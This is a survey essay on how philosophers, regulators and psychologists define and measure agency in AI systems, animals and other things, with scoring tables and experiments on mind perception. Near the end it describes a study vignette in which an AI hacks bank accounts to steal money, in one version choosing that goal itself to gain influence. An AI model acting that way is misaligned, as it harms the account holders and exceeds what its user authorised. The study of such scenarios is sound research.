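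The intentionality scale is the most demanding. For beliefs, Dung borrows an account designed for animals. It requires informational states that are separate from motives, combine with one another, represent things or properties, and change in response to new evidence. For a belief to be the system's own reason, the system must also be able to represent it as a reason and approve or reject it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that certain learning programs already act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only the high level of goal-directedness, which has its own scale.

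Dung thinks that an account limited to "agent" and "not an agent" is uninformative, especially if it counts only humans as agents, or nearly all animals and AI systems. Such an account could not describe how a bacterium, a cat and a chess program differ in agency. This is a good reason to want scales, but agency could come in degrees and still have a definition.

### Goals and habits

The first scale relies on a distinction from psychology between goal-directed and habitual control. Under goal-directed control, a system represents separately how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to it. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

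EV(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × V(s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the system does a, and V(s) is the value of s. Under habitual control, the system stores a value for each action, learned from how well that action has worked in similar situations. It does not represent the outcome that made the action worthwhile.

Suppose a rat presses a lever that delivers a food pellet nine times out of ten. If a pellet is worth 10 to the rat and doing nothing is worth 0, pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rat would press whether it acted from habit or to get the food, so we could not tell which by ordinary observation.

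The outcome-devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed from habitual behaviour. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an early version in 1981. In a typical experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by making the rats ill after they eat it, and returns them to the lever but gives them no food. If the pellet is now worth −5, the goal-directed rat works out that pressing is worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 and presses less. The habitual rat still has a value of 9 stored for pressing, so it keeps pressing. Food is withheld because a habitual rat that tasted the bad pellets after pressing could learn a new value for the action.

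Researchers can run similar tests on AI systems, and they can also inspect the algorithm. Dung links the distinction to two types of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. In one type the system models the outcomes of its actions, and in the other it learns the values of actions directly.

The test measures something real, but it is unclear whether this is a higher degree of Dung's minimal goal-directedness. The minimal level concerns behaviour that persists despite disturbances, as in the behavioural definitions of the 1940s to 1970s, while the high level concerns how the system chooses. A program with fixed responses could keep reaching its target through far more disturbances than a program that calculates outcomes but stops after minor disturbances. Deciding which program is more goal-directed requires judging how much each property counts.

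The autonomy scale has the same difficulty, since it combines starting one's own activity with learning. The wasp starts its own activity but learns little. A chatbot waits for a prompt, though it has learned nearly everything it can do. Dung ranks the wasp higher, because in his account learning only raises the score of a system that already starts its own activity.

### Four scales with levels

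In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of agents from computer science, extracted four properties (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), and set out numbered levels for each. They adapted the autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. In the table, the "principal" is the person or group that directs the system.

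| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does a single task alone | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence | Masters closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across several different domains |
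| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | Can do every human cognitive task |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. A simulated environment, such as a game, has strict boundaries and often allows a reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people, for instance by advising them. In a physical environment, it acts directly on material objects.

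| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, moving one column to the right adds as much as moving one row down. A robot that can make small physical changes therefore has the same efficacy as an adviser with considerable influence on people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these weights may need adjusting for particular uses. Their three environments also leave out software that transfers money between bank accounts, which affects the real world with no person in between but doesn't touch a material object.

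They assessed four systems in 2025, including Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Waymo, a self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo picks its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and it can affect only the board. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Claude's tools let it control a browser and call other software, so it can carry out longer sequences of actions. Waymo drives without a human operator and its effects on the road are hard to undo, but it can only drive. The scores are informed judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for better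 ways to measure each property.

The scores also apply to a system in a particular setting. The same language model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and memory in its scaffold, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. Unlike the earlier definitions, this view explains why people treat a chatbot and the same model with tools as different kinds of thing.

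### Which system has more agency?

Dung allows the unqualified claim that system A has more agency than system B only if A scores at least as high as B on every scale and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this relation dominance.

Applied to the 2025 scores, the rule ranks three of the six possible pairs. Claude with tools has more agency than both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The rule does not rank Waymo against Claude, because Waymo scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and Claude scores higher on generality. It also does not rank ChatGPT-3.5 against Waymo or AlphaGo.

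Adding scales tends to reduce the number of pairs of systems that can be ranked. If the scales were independent and no two systems ever tied, the chance that one of two systems would lead on all n scales would be 2 × (1/2)^n, which is one in eight for four scales and one in sixteen for five. Real scores often rise together, since tools and better reasoning can improve several at once, so the rule can rank more pairs in practice. Dung accepts that some pairs can't be ranked and doesn't think it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

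A complete ranking requires combining the scores, and the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, Waymo's total is 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 and Claude's is 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 13. If generality counts three times as much as each of the other scales, Waymo gets 18 and Claude gets 19. Claude leads whenever the weight on generality exceeds the combined weight on autonomy and efficacy. The concept of agency does not seem to settle what the weights should be. Someone concerned with road accidents and someone concerned with the replacement of office workers could reasonably choose different ones.

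Even equal weights are less neutral than they look, because the numbers only put the levels in order. Nothing shows that the step from generality 2 to 3 is as large as the step from autonomy 3 to 4. Renumbering the generality levels as 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 would keep their order but raise Claude's total to 15 and leave Waymo's at 14. Dominance does not have this problem, since it depends only on order.

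In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) weight their dimensions equally without discussing the choice. They score systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, in two groups of four. Cognitive agency covers knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms, and environmental agency covers perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context. They then add up the scores in each group and treat 6 points as high. Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which automate office tasks, score 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 for environmental agency and so are classed as "task agents". If perception counted half as much, the same agents would score 5.5 and be classed as "simple agents".

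One of the eight scales is also doubtful as a measure of agency. Wissuchek and Zschech score a system higher if it adjusts its conduct to social and ethical norms than if it ignores them. A ruthless system would then have less agency than an equally capable considerate one, yet a swindler is no less an agent than an honest trader. Ethical conduct may still be worth assessing in an AI system.

### Where the scales conflict

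Other recent proposals differ on what belongs on the list. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as separate from agency. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention, in a broad sense that covers machines, and carry it out. Autonomy is how far a system's developers have designed it to operate without its user. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised therefore has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but often asks its user for guidance.

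Their five levels of autonomy describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and asks for help. At the highest, the system does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

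Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by testing a system without a user and then adding help until it performs well enough. This would partly measure competence, because a weak system that its developers meant to run alone would need help to pass and so would get a low autonomy level.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat autonomy and agency as separate scales and divide agency into five levels. The levels are working only on supplied material, using safe internal tools, reading outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo, and making changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They also argue that the two scales are coupled, and that a highly autonomous system should have less power to act because people check it less and so catch fewer errors. This is compatible with the claim that autonomy and agency can vary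 independently, because it concerns which combinations are acceptable in regulated work, not which are possible.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want a measure of agency for language-model systems that is independent of intelligence. The measure has three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation and goal persistence. They propose finding patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to each dimension and turning those patterns up or down with "agency sliders". The idea builds on earlier work in which researchers found and adjusted a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their version still needs testing.

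| Account | Acting without people | Affecting the world | Goals | Planning or reasoning | Breadth or flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | – |
| Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution | – | Goal complexity | – | Adaptability, environmental complexity |
| Dung | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal-directedness, intentionality | Planning | Part of autonomy |
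| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Part of goal complexity | Generality |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | Operation | Interactivity | Part of alignment with norms | Reasoning | Knowledge scope, self-improvement |
| Feng and colleagues | Autonomy, separate from agency | Agency | Part of agency | – | – |
| Boddy and Joseph | Independent operation | – | Goal persistence, preference rigidity | Left out as intelligence | Left out as intelligence |
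| Safin and Balta | Autonomy, separate from agency | Agency | – | – | – |

Every account has a scale for acting without human involvement, and most have one for affecting the world, but scales with the same name can order systems differently. Dung holds that a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy, whereas a program acting in a video game has a little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo on efficacy because they think advising people matters more than playing a board game. They also give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy, while Dung gives ChatGPT none.

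The scales for flexibility conflict more deeply. Dung regards cats as highly autonomous partly because they gain new preferences during their lives. Boddy and Joseph hold that keeping the same preferences increases agency. A creature with fixed habits, such as the wasp, could score high on their scale and low on Dung's. Don Ross, who proposed insects as the typical agents because their preferences are so stable, would side with Boddy and Joseph. The two scales suit different purposes, since a regulator may worry about a system that won't change its aims, while a student of animal minds is interested in the ability to learn.

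### The condition that remains

Both main accounts keep a necessary condition for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write at level 0 of their goal scale that an entity "that does not pursue a goal is not an agent". They also write that an entity unable to influence its environment is not an agent. This second condition is hard to reconcile with their efficacy scale, whose lowest level describes an AI agent that can only observe.

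On Dung's account, a system is an agent if it reaches the minimum on any scale. Dung also argues that no system can score on the other four scales unless it is minimally goal-directed. A robot that picked its movements at random would move by itself and affect the world, but its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, so it would not score on autonomy or efficacy. It follows that a system is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed. This is a classical necessary and sufficient condition, and it is easy to meet. Bacteria, chess programs and large language models all meet it, while tables and pocket calculators do not.

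This condition brings back the old problems about goals. Dung uses Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal helps to predict or explain what a system does. The calculator fails because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. But a marble in a bowl keeps returning to the bottom, so this reason does not exclude it. Dung could answer that physics already predicts the marble well, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. But physics could in principle predict the bacterium too, so this answer needs an account of whose predictions count.

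A defender of profiles could abandon the condition and give everything a profile. A thunderstorm starts without a prompt and has large physical effects that nobody supervises, so it would score highly on autonomy and efficacy. Few people would accept this as a measure of agency. It is also hard to say why these scales belong in the profile, and weight and temperature do not, without some idea of what agents are. Dung answers that the scales are useful and that earlier research has connected each of them with agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel appeal to the seven definitions they compared, but they admit that not all of them explicitly include generality.

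Dung could also reply that we learn almost nothing about a language model from knowing that it meets the same condition as a bacterium, and that nearly all the useful information is in the scores above the minimum. That is a fair defence of using profiles, but it makes them a supplement to a definition rather than an alternative to one.

### Profiles and regulation

The case for profiles is strongest in regulation, because knowing only that something is an agent isn't enough to decide how to regulate it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match each scale with a type of safeguard. High autonomy calls for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system, and high efficacy calls for safety requirements and impact assessments. Complex goals make it harder to check that a system is doing what people want, so they may call for tools that examine its internal reasoning. Generality affects whether the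 rules should cover one sector or many. A regulator can require road tests of Waymo and broader checks of Claude even though the dominance rule cannot rank the two.

Dung's discussion of ethics supports the same point. If an AI system could matter morally because of its agency, the intentionality scale would be the most relevant, since a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them may thereby come to care about them. For the risk that a system seeks power, the relevant scales are more likely to be autonomy, efficacy and planning. Knowing only that a system is an agent would not be enough to treat these questions separately.

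A rule either applies to a system or doesn't, so the regulator still has to turn scores back into categories. A rule might cover every system that scores at least 3 on both autonomy and efficacy, which on the 2025 scores would include Claude with tools and Waymo but not the other two. This defines a category for a particular purpose without needing an overall total. Boddy and Joseph's proposed legal ceilings on agency could work the same way, with a separate limit for each dimension, but their sliders would first have to be reliable.

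A low autonomy score can also understate a system's risk. Feng and colleagues describe one system that can earn money by itself and another that can do so once its user approves one step. The second is less autonomous, but they think the risks are similar if approval is that easy. They propose that an independent body should issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which a system may operate. A certificate would need renewing when the system's tools or environment change.

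Scores on these scales cannot settle legal questions about kinds of agency. For example, Waymo's score of 4 for autonomy does not determine whether one of its cars could be liable for an accident. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Three of the eight combinations are conventional, including the one that covers companies, which are collective, non-human legal agents. An AI system that was a legal agent in its own right would belong to one of the two controversial combinations, alongside animals.

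Official bodies have so far mostly listed features. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that Singapore launched a voluntary framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, quote its definition, which covers systems that use AI agents and can plan several steps ahead to reach a given objective. The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and says that agents "usually" have some ability to plan and act independently over several steps towards a goal that the user sets. The wording is close to a cluster account, and the definition has no levels.

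The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar approach. Its paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) identifies the features that existing definitions cite most often and relates them to the OECD's own definition of an AI system. Raji and Bashir found no framework specific to agentic AI in the European Union or the United States, and considered Singapore's the only formal one. This conclusion depends on what counts as a framework, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) also lists guidance on AI agents from the government of New South Wales and from Britain's data protection regulator.

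The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both cover AI in general and, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe them, classify systems by risk. The main scale established in regulation is the one for self-driving cars. It has worked there with one dimension and one kind of task, so regulators have not had to weigh one scale against another.

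## The view that the unity lies in the observer

Anyone who lists the features of agency has to explain why those features belong on the list and others don't. One possible answer is that they are the features that make people react to something as an agent. A pun, a pratfall and a cat that misjudges its jump have little in common except that people laugh at them, and nobody expects to learn what funniness is by examining only the cat. Humans, insects, companies and chess programs might similarly belong together only because people react to all of them by asking what they are trying to do.

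"Agent" could still have necessary and sufficient conditions on this view. For example, an agent might be anything that most people would describe as pursuing a goal after watching it for a while. But this definition refers to observers, as does Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as", and agents might have nothing in common except that people would describe them this way.

This view has several versions. Okasha considers whether people project goals onto nature. Daniel Dennett treated goals as patterns that an observer can use to predict behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system has agency only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it.

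### Goals as projections

Nagel and Mayr disagreed about what makes a process goal-directed, but Okasha points out that both took for granted that they knew which processes are goal-directed. They tested their definitions against these processes and assumed that the processes form a natural kind, a category that, like gold, exists regardless of how people classify things. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that they form one.

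- Biologists constantly talk about functions, but outside neuroscience and psychology they seldom use the term "goal-directed".
- The list is very mixed. It includes the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature, migration, writing an article and the running of an engine. All of these may reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but someone who finds out how a salamander regrows a leg learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream.
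- Many psychological studies suggest that people, from a young age, see purposes where there are none and prefer explanations by purpose to explanations by mechanism. Scientists and philosophers may do the same.

Perhaps, then, the processes on the list have in common only the way they strike us. A firefly's mating display looks like what we would see if the firefly were consciously aiming at a mate. A tadpole's development looks as if a designer with a frog in mind had arranged it. This differs from Woodfield's view, on which a thing has a goal only if something inside it really resembles wanting. If goals are projections, nothing inside the tadpole needs to resemble wanting, as long as the tadpole strikes us this way. Okasha offers this view only as a fallback, in case the processes turn out not to share an inner representation of the goal.

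The variety of the list is good evidence against a natural kind but weaker evidence against a definition. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches work in different ways, but they are all devices for telling the time. The argument from bias also has a problem, because it relies on a difference between real and merely apparent goals. People can see purposes where there are none only if some things lack purposes and others have them.

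Portia spiders illustrate the difference. They will take a long detour to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they appear to survey the ground before setting out. Experimenters found that the spiders do not plan the route but decide which way to move at each moment by whether they can see horizontal lines, and this rule leads them round the obstacle. Someone who credited the spiders with a plan was projecting, but we can say so only because we can find out whether an animal plans. Okasha also thinks that if inner representations cause much of what humans do, they probably cause some of what other animals do, since we share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. His projection argument therefore applies to the whole mixed list of goal-directed processes, not to every claim that an animal has a goal.

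### Goals as patterns that help prediction

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer uses the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will do what its programmers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes it wants to win and knows the position on the board, and asks what move it ought to make. The intentional stance is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it can give an answer in seconds where the physical stance would take an impossibly long calculation.

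According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and there is no further question about whether it really has them. This does not let people attribute goals as they please. Dennett imagined someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The description fits the lectern's behaviour, but it predicts only that the lectern will stay where it is, which we already knew.

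In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained in what sense the goals are real. Suppose that someone has to transmit a picture made of thousands of black and white dots. If the picture is random, the shortest description lists every dot. If it shows regular stripes with a few stray dots, "stripes of this width, with these exceptions" is much shorter, and the stripes are a real pattern even if nobody has noticed them. Talk of goals is likewise a short description of a long series of movements. Dennett also imagined Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. If they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would still be missing something real about the stockbroker.

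Okasha finds a pattern of this kind in evolutionary biology, although he is not committed to Dennett's general view. Biologists sometimes write that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this, but the phrase is useful because natural selection has shaped most of an organism's traits to serve one overall end, reproduction, so the whole organism resembles an agent with a goal.

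An ant infected with the lancet liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it and so let the parasite complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging benefits the ant, but its climbing benefits the fluke. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would misunderstand it, and the mistake would be due to facts about the ant, not about the biologist.

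This makes Dennett's view much less dependent on observers than it first seems, because whether the intentional stance works isn't up to the people who choose to take it. It also answers the objection, which arose for Dung's use of the same test, that physics could in principle predict what a bacterium does without mentioning goals. The test is whether a description in terms of goals is shorter than the alternatives for the accuracy it gives, and that doesn't depend on what anyone can calculate.

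The test leaves open how much shorter a description that mentions goals has to be than one that doesn't. The marble in the bowl is an easy case, because "it rolls downhill until it stops" is as short as "it wants to reach the bottom". A thermostat is harder, since "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" could describe either its goal or its design. People who think that goals require the right inner states will say that the test is misplaced. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Someone taking the intentional stance might predict its replies very well, but many people would deny that it understands or wants anything.

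### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning, rearrange Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency into four: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that checking any of the four requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

The most familiar choice is where to draw the boundary. If someone feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We can treat all the layers of a learning program's neural network as the agent, or only the last few, and what counts as the agent's best policy can depend on which we choose. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, and in some cases one reasonable set of variables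 reveals an agent while another does not.

Goals are the central case. Any system that produces outputs fits some goal perfectly. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal behaves just like one whose goal is to send it. Researchers in reinforcement learning face a precise version of this problem when they try to work out from a system's behaviour which reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a value, it is maximising. A function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with all possible behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. To rule it out, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness.

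Whether a system is adaptive depends on what we count as a change. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if adapting means varying its output with its input, but not if it means revising its rule.

Together the four choices make up a frame, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a frame. They compare agency to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and both descriptions are correct. Motion is still real, and physicists can convert a description of it in one frame into a description in another, but nobody has worked out a similar conversion for agency. The argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

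Some of this relativity comes only from words with more than one meaning. A botanist counts tomatoes as fruit and a cook doesn't, but this doesn't make being a fruit relative to an observer in any interesting way. Similarly, once we say which sense of "adaptive" we mean, whether the program adapts doesn't depend on the observer. The argument about goals is stronger, because two people could agree on what "goal" means and on everything a system has done, and still credit it with different goals. But this argument concerns systems known only by their inputs and outputs. If a goal is an inner representation, looking inside the system might settle which goal it has.

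A concept can also be frame-dependent and still have a definition. "Larger than" has an exact meaning even though a thing is larger only relative to something else, and "is an agent relative to frame F" might have exact conditions too.

| | Projection | Useful interpretation | Relativity to a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents have in common | A reaction that they cause in people | Goal-talk describes them more efficiently than its rivals | They meet the conditions for agency in the chosen frame |
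| Would wolves have goals if there were no people? | No | Yes, because the pattern would still be there | Yes, relative to some frames |
| If two people disagree about a thermostat | Neither has the facts on their side | The one whose description predicts better is right | Both may be right, if they use different frames |

Another version comes from sociology and anthropology. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that people grant agency to one another, and to some other things, when they hold them accountable. Individuals do not have agency in any quantity, and who receives it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. On this view, calling AI models "increasingly agentic" makes no sense as a measurement. It may also suit the companies that build the models, because a model regarded as an agent can be blamed for what it does. The account describes how a company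 or a chatbot comes to count as an agent in a given society, but people also argue about whether something deserves to be held accountable, usually by pointing to what it can do.

### Moving shapes and perceived minds

Experiments can show what leads people to see something as an agent, and how far this depends on the observer, though they cannot settle whether goals are real. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens. They showed it twice to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

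Another 36 students were told to interpret the shapes as people. They largely agreed, and 35 called the large triangle aggressive, angry or something similar. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, and 33 said that the disc went into the house because it was afraid or wanted shelter.

This is often taken as the clearest evidence that people project agency, but the shapes did not move at random. Heider and Simmel moved the cardboard pieces by hand between exposures to make scenes they themselves described as a fight and a chase. The viewers recognised what the film-makers had put into the film, so in one sense they detected real purposes and attributed them to the wrong things.

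Another 44 students watched the film backwards, so the events they saw did not follow a planned story. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more than those from the forward showing, from a prisoner escaping his executioners to a couple quarrelling over a child. The questions asked what kind of person each shape was, so the human descriptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, the two showings suggest that people readily see agents in moving shapes, and that how far they agree depends on what the shapes do.

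*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs, including a fetus, a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Each survey asked about one capacity or one personal judgement, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. The 18 capacities fell into two groups. "Experience" covered 11 of them, such as hunger, fear and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. "Agency" covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

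The two dimensions correlated with different moral judgements. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

"Agency" here means having certain mental abilities, not just pursuing goals, so a bacterium would score close to zero. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. In four studies, described in an abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduces, Kara Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities, related to the body, the heart and the mind, and each group included some capacities for experience and some for agency. Other researchers have reported a single dimension. The number probably depends on which capacities researchers ask about and whether they compare characters or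 individual judges, so it is a poor guide to how many components agency itself has.

An average can also hide what individuals think. The fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state received middling average ratings for experience, which according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) suggests that people disagree about whether either can experience anything. If half the respondents think something definitely has a mind and half think it definitely doesn't, the average will be in the middle even though nobody gave it a middle rating.

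Attributions also depend partly on the observer's needs. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) reviews several studies in which people who wanted to feel in control, or to predict what would happen, attributed more mind to God and to other people. Both projection and Dennett's view can explain this. Someone who wants to predict a thing has a good reason to try the intentional stance, but wanting to predict it does not make the stance more accurate.

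### What leads infants to see an agent

Researchers can't ask infants whether something is an agent, so they usually measure how long infants look. Infants lose interest in an event they have watched repeatedly, and look longer when they see a change they take to be important.

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed nine-month-olds a person's hand reaching for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. In some trials the hand moved as before and so grasped the other toy, and in others it took a new path to the same toy. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, as if they had understood the reach as aimed at a particular toy. They showed no such pattern when an inanimate object the size of an arm touched the toy instead. Six-month-olds also responded to a change in which toy the hand grasped, but not to the same change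 when a mechanical device did the grasping.

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a film in which a small ball repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger ball. When the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer if the small ball kept making the familiar jump than if it took the new, direct route. Other infants had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way, when jumping was unnecessary, and they did not look longer at it. The ball had no face or hands, and the infants seem to have responded to whether its movement was an efficient way to get somewhere. In 1999 the same group found this pattern at nine months, even when the film gave no sign that the ball moved by itself.

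Susan Johnson and colleagues (1998) tested whether twelve-month-olds turn to look where another being is looking. They used an unfamiliar furry object that turned towards one side of the room. Infants followed its turn if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed its lights in response to their own sounds and movements. They usually didn't follow it if it had no face and had beeped and flashed regardless of what they did. Johnson and Y. Alpha Shimizu (2004) later found that twelve-month-olds took a strange green object to be aiming at a target if it had first interacted with an adult, but not if it had moved in a similar but apparently random way.

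Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself, had no face and did not respond to anybody. After the box had repeatedly gone to one of two objects, the infants looked longer when it went to the other, as they do with a human hand.

Together, the results of these experiments fit a cluster account. A face, a response to the infant's behaviour, or self-propelled movement towards an object can each be enough in some settings, and none is necessary. The evidence is imperfect, because following a turn and expecting a thing to pursue the same object may be different abilities, and no single experiment varied every cue with infants of the same age.

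Psychologists also disagree about what the cues do. Some think infants use them to decide whether something is an agent and only then look for its goal. Gergely and Csibra think infants attribute a goal to anything whose movement is an efficient way to reach some end in the circumstances. If they are right, much of the variety in the cues is superficial, and infants apply a single principle that is much closer to a definition. This principle resembles the plasticity that the behavioural theorists required, because an efficient mover takes a different route when the obstacles change.

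### Chatbots and AI agents

Researchers can change what people are told about an AI system without changing the system itself. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and drew on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

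People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference. A repeat of the study with 604 people nine months later found the same effect. Since the models were the same for everyone, the effect must come from the observers.

A five-minute video raised the overall average by about a third of a point, which was small compared with the differences between kinds of capacity. Across all groups of participants, people rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering 4.60 on average, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones such as getting tired 1.12. "Having intentions" and "holding beliefs" were in a low-rated group, along with self-awareness. People therefore tended to credit language models with reasoning much more than with the group of capacities that includes intentions, although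 philosophers often treat the two as parts of one ability to act for reasons.

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, similarly tried to shift people's beliefs before they talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Half of the 46 participants read that the chatbot had a mind and half read that it did not, but the descriptions made no statistically significant difference to how much mind participants saw in it afterwards. The sample was too small to show that descriptions lose their effect once people can judge for themselves.

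Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the system instead. About 160 people read a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version the user orders the hacking. In another the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In the third the AI also sets the goal, because it has concluded that money would increase its influence. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user had caused the losses.

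| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The means | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI's rating rose by 17 points when it chose the means, and did not rise again when it also chose the goal. If people were adding up features of agency, one would expect a further rise. They may instead be asking who decided on the crime, which changes between the first two rows of the table but not between the last two. The experiment can't separate this from a judgement about the AI's autonomy, because a user who leaves the means to the AI also hasn't ordered a crime. It also measured responsibility, which is at best an indirect sign of whether people regard the AI as an agent.

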